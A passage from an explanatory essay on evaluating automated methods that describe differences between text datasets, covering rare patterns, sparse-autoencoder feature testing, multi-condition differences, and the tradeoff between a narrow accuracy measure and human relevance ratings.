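The remedy is again to report both how often a description holds and how much the outcome changes when it does. But confirming a rare difference takes many texts. With 500 reviews per airline, the evaluator would expect five reports of smoke for one airline and none for the other. If smoke were equally common on both, a split like that would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. The judge's specificity must also be very high, as with the lizard pictures.

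A system also has to notice rare patterns. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with ten machine-written texts hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The hidden texts combine properties that rarely go together, such as Croatian and many emojis. The method looks for pairs of features that are active together unusually often but have labels with unrelated meanings, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". It recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the texts found the combinations when the dataset was shuffled into some orders but missed them in others. The test covered only combinations within one dataset, not differences between two, and a person still has to decide which unusual pairs matter.

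### Differences that need more than one sentence

Suppose one airline's reviews are positive about short flights and negative about long ones, and another's are the reverse. If each airline has equal numbers of reviews about short and long flights, "is positive" and "is about a long flight" both have a V of 0, even though together they identify the airline every time.

A single statement could join the two conditions with "and" and "or", but such statements soon become unreadable. Zhong and colleagues (2023) suggest a small decision tree with one plain question at each branch. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a method called NLParam to build statistical models whose parameters are short descriptions. The evaluator can score such a model by its prediction error, but a low error doesn't show that each description in it is right. NLParam recovered few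 of the planted topics.

### Why matching people doesn't settle these questions

A system that matches the human baseline can still have all these faults, because people's descriptions can have them too. A person who earns a bonus for low error has an incentive to write "achieves higher scores". Someone who reads the happy moments may notice the mentions of family and overlook the mentions of people in general. A person who reads only 20 reviews will probably miss the rare mentions of smoke.

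The system and the person can have equal errors even if they found different things. For example, one may have written about legroom and the other about delays.

Carlson describes a more general problem, the *streetlight effect*, in which researchers measure only what is easy or obvious to measure. If the human writers and the relevance raters share the same assumptions, the writers may leave an unexpected finding out of the baseline, and the raters may give it a low rating when a system proposes it.

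Carlson instead uses a sparse autoencoder to mark each text for roughly 10,000 concepts, then tests all of them for a difference between the groups. The statistical procedure limits the chance of *k* or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses *k*. A language model then describes the concepts that pass. This approach reduces the influence of the researcher's expectations, but it can't find a concept that the autoencoder never learned. The statistical guarantee covers the numerical features, not their descriptions, so Carlson scores the descriptions separately on held-out texts.

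### The case for a narrow measure

The sorting test is meant to measure only whether a difference exists and how large it is. Zhong and colleagues (2023) kept relevance separate because it depends on what the user wants to know, whereas the existence and size of a difference can be determined more or less objectively.

Combining the error rate and the ratings into one score could rank an exciting false description above a dull finding that is correct. The ratings assume that a description is true, so a false one can still get full marks. The paper's example is the claim that something can travel faster than light, which would be very meaningful if it were true.

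This defence is convincing for single descriptions, but it fails if people rank systems by error alone. Suppose one system describes the essays with "achieves higher scores" (V = 1) and "argues for abortion" (V = 0.10), while another gives two descriptions of style (V = 0.15 and V = 0.12). The first system's average V is 0.55 and the second's is 0.135. If blind raters first set V to zero for irrelevant descriptions, the first system's average falls to 0 and the second's stays at 0.135.

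Separate ratings have drawbacks too. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery with language models, describes human ratings as subjective, expensive and hard to reproduce. Some ratings also depend partly on V. Zhong and colleagues rated *significance*, meaning how useful a finding would be to the user. For a retailer, "says the wrench is missing" gets 2 points because it leads directly to a repair, while a general complaint that the product is bad gets 0. But a missing wrench is more urgent if it appears in half of all complaints than if it appears in one in a thousand. Raters should therefore judge relevance before they see any scores, and significance after they have seen how often the description holds in each group.
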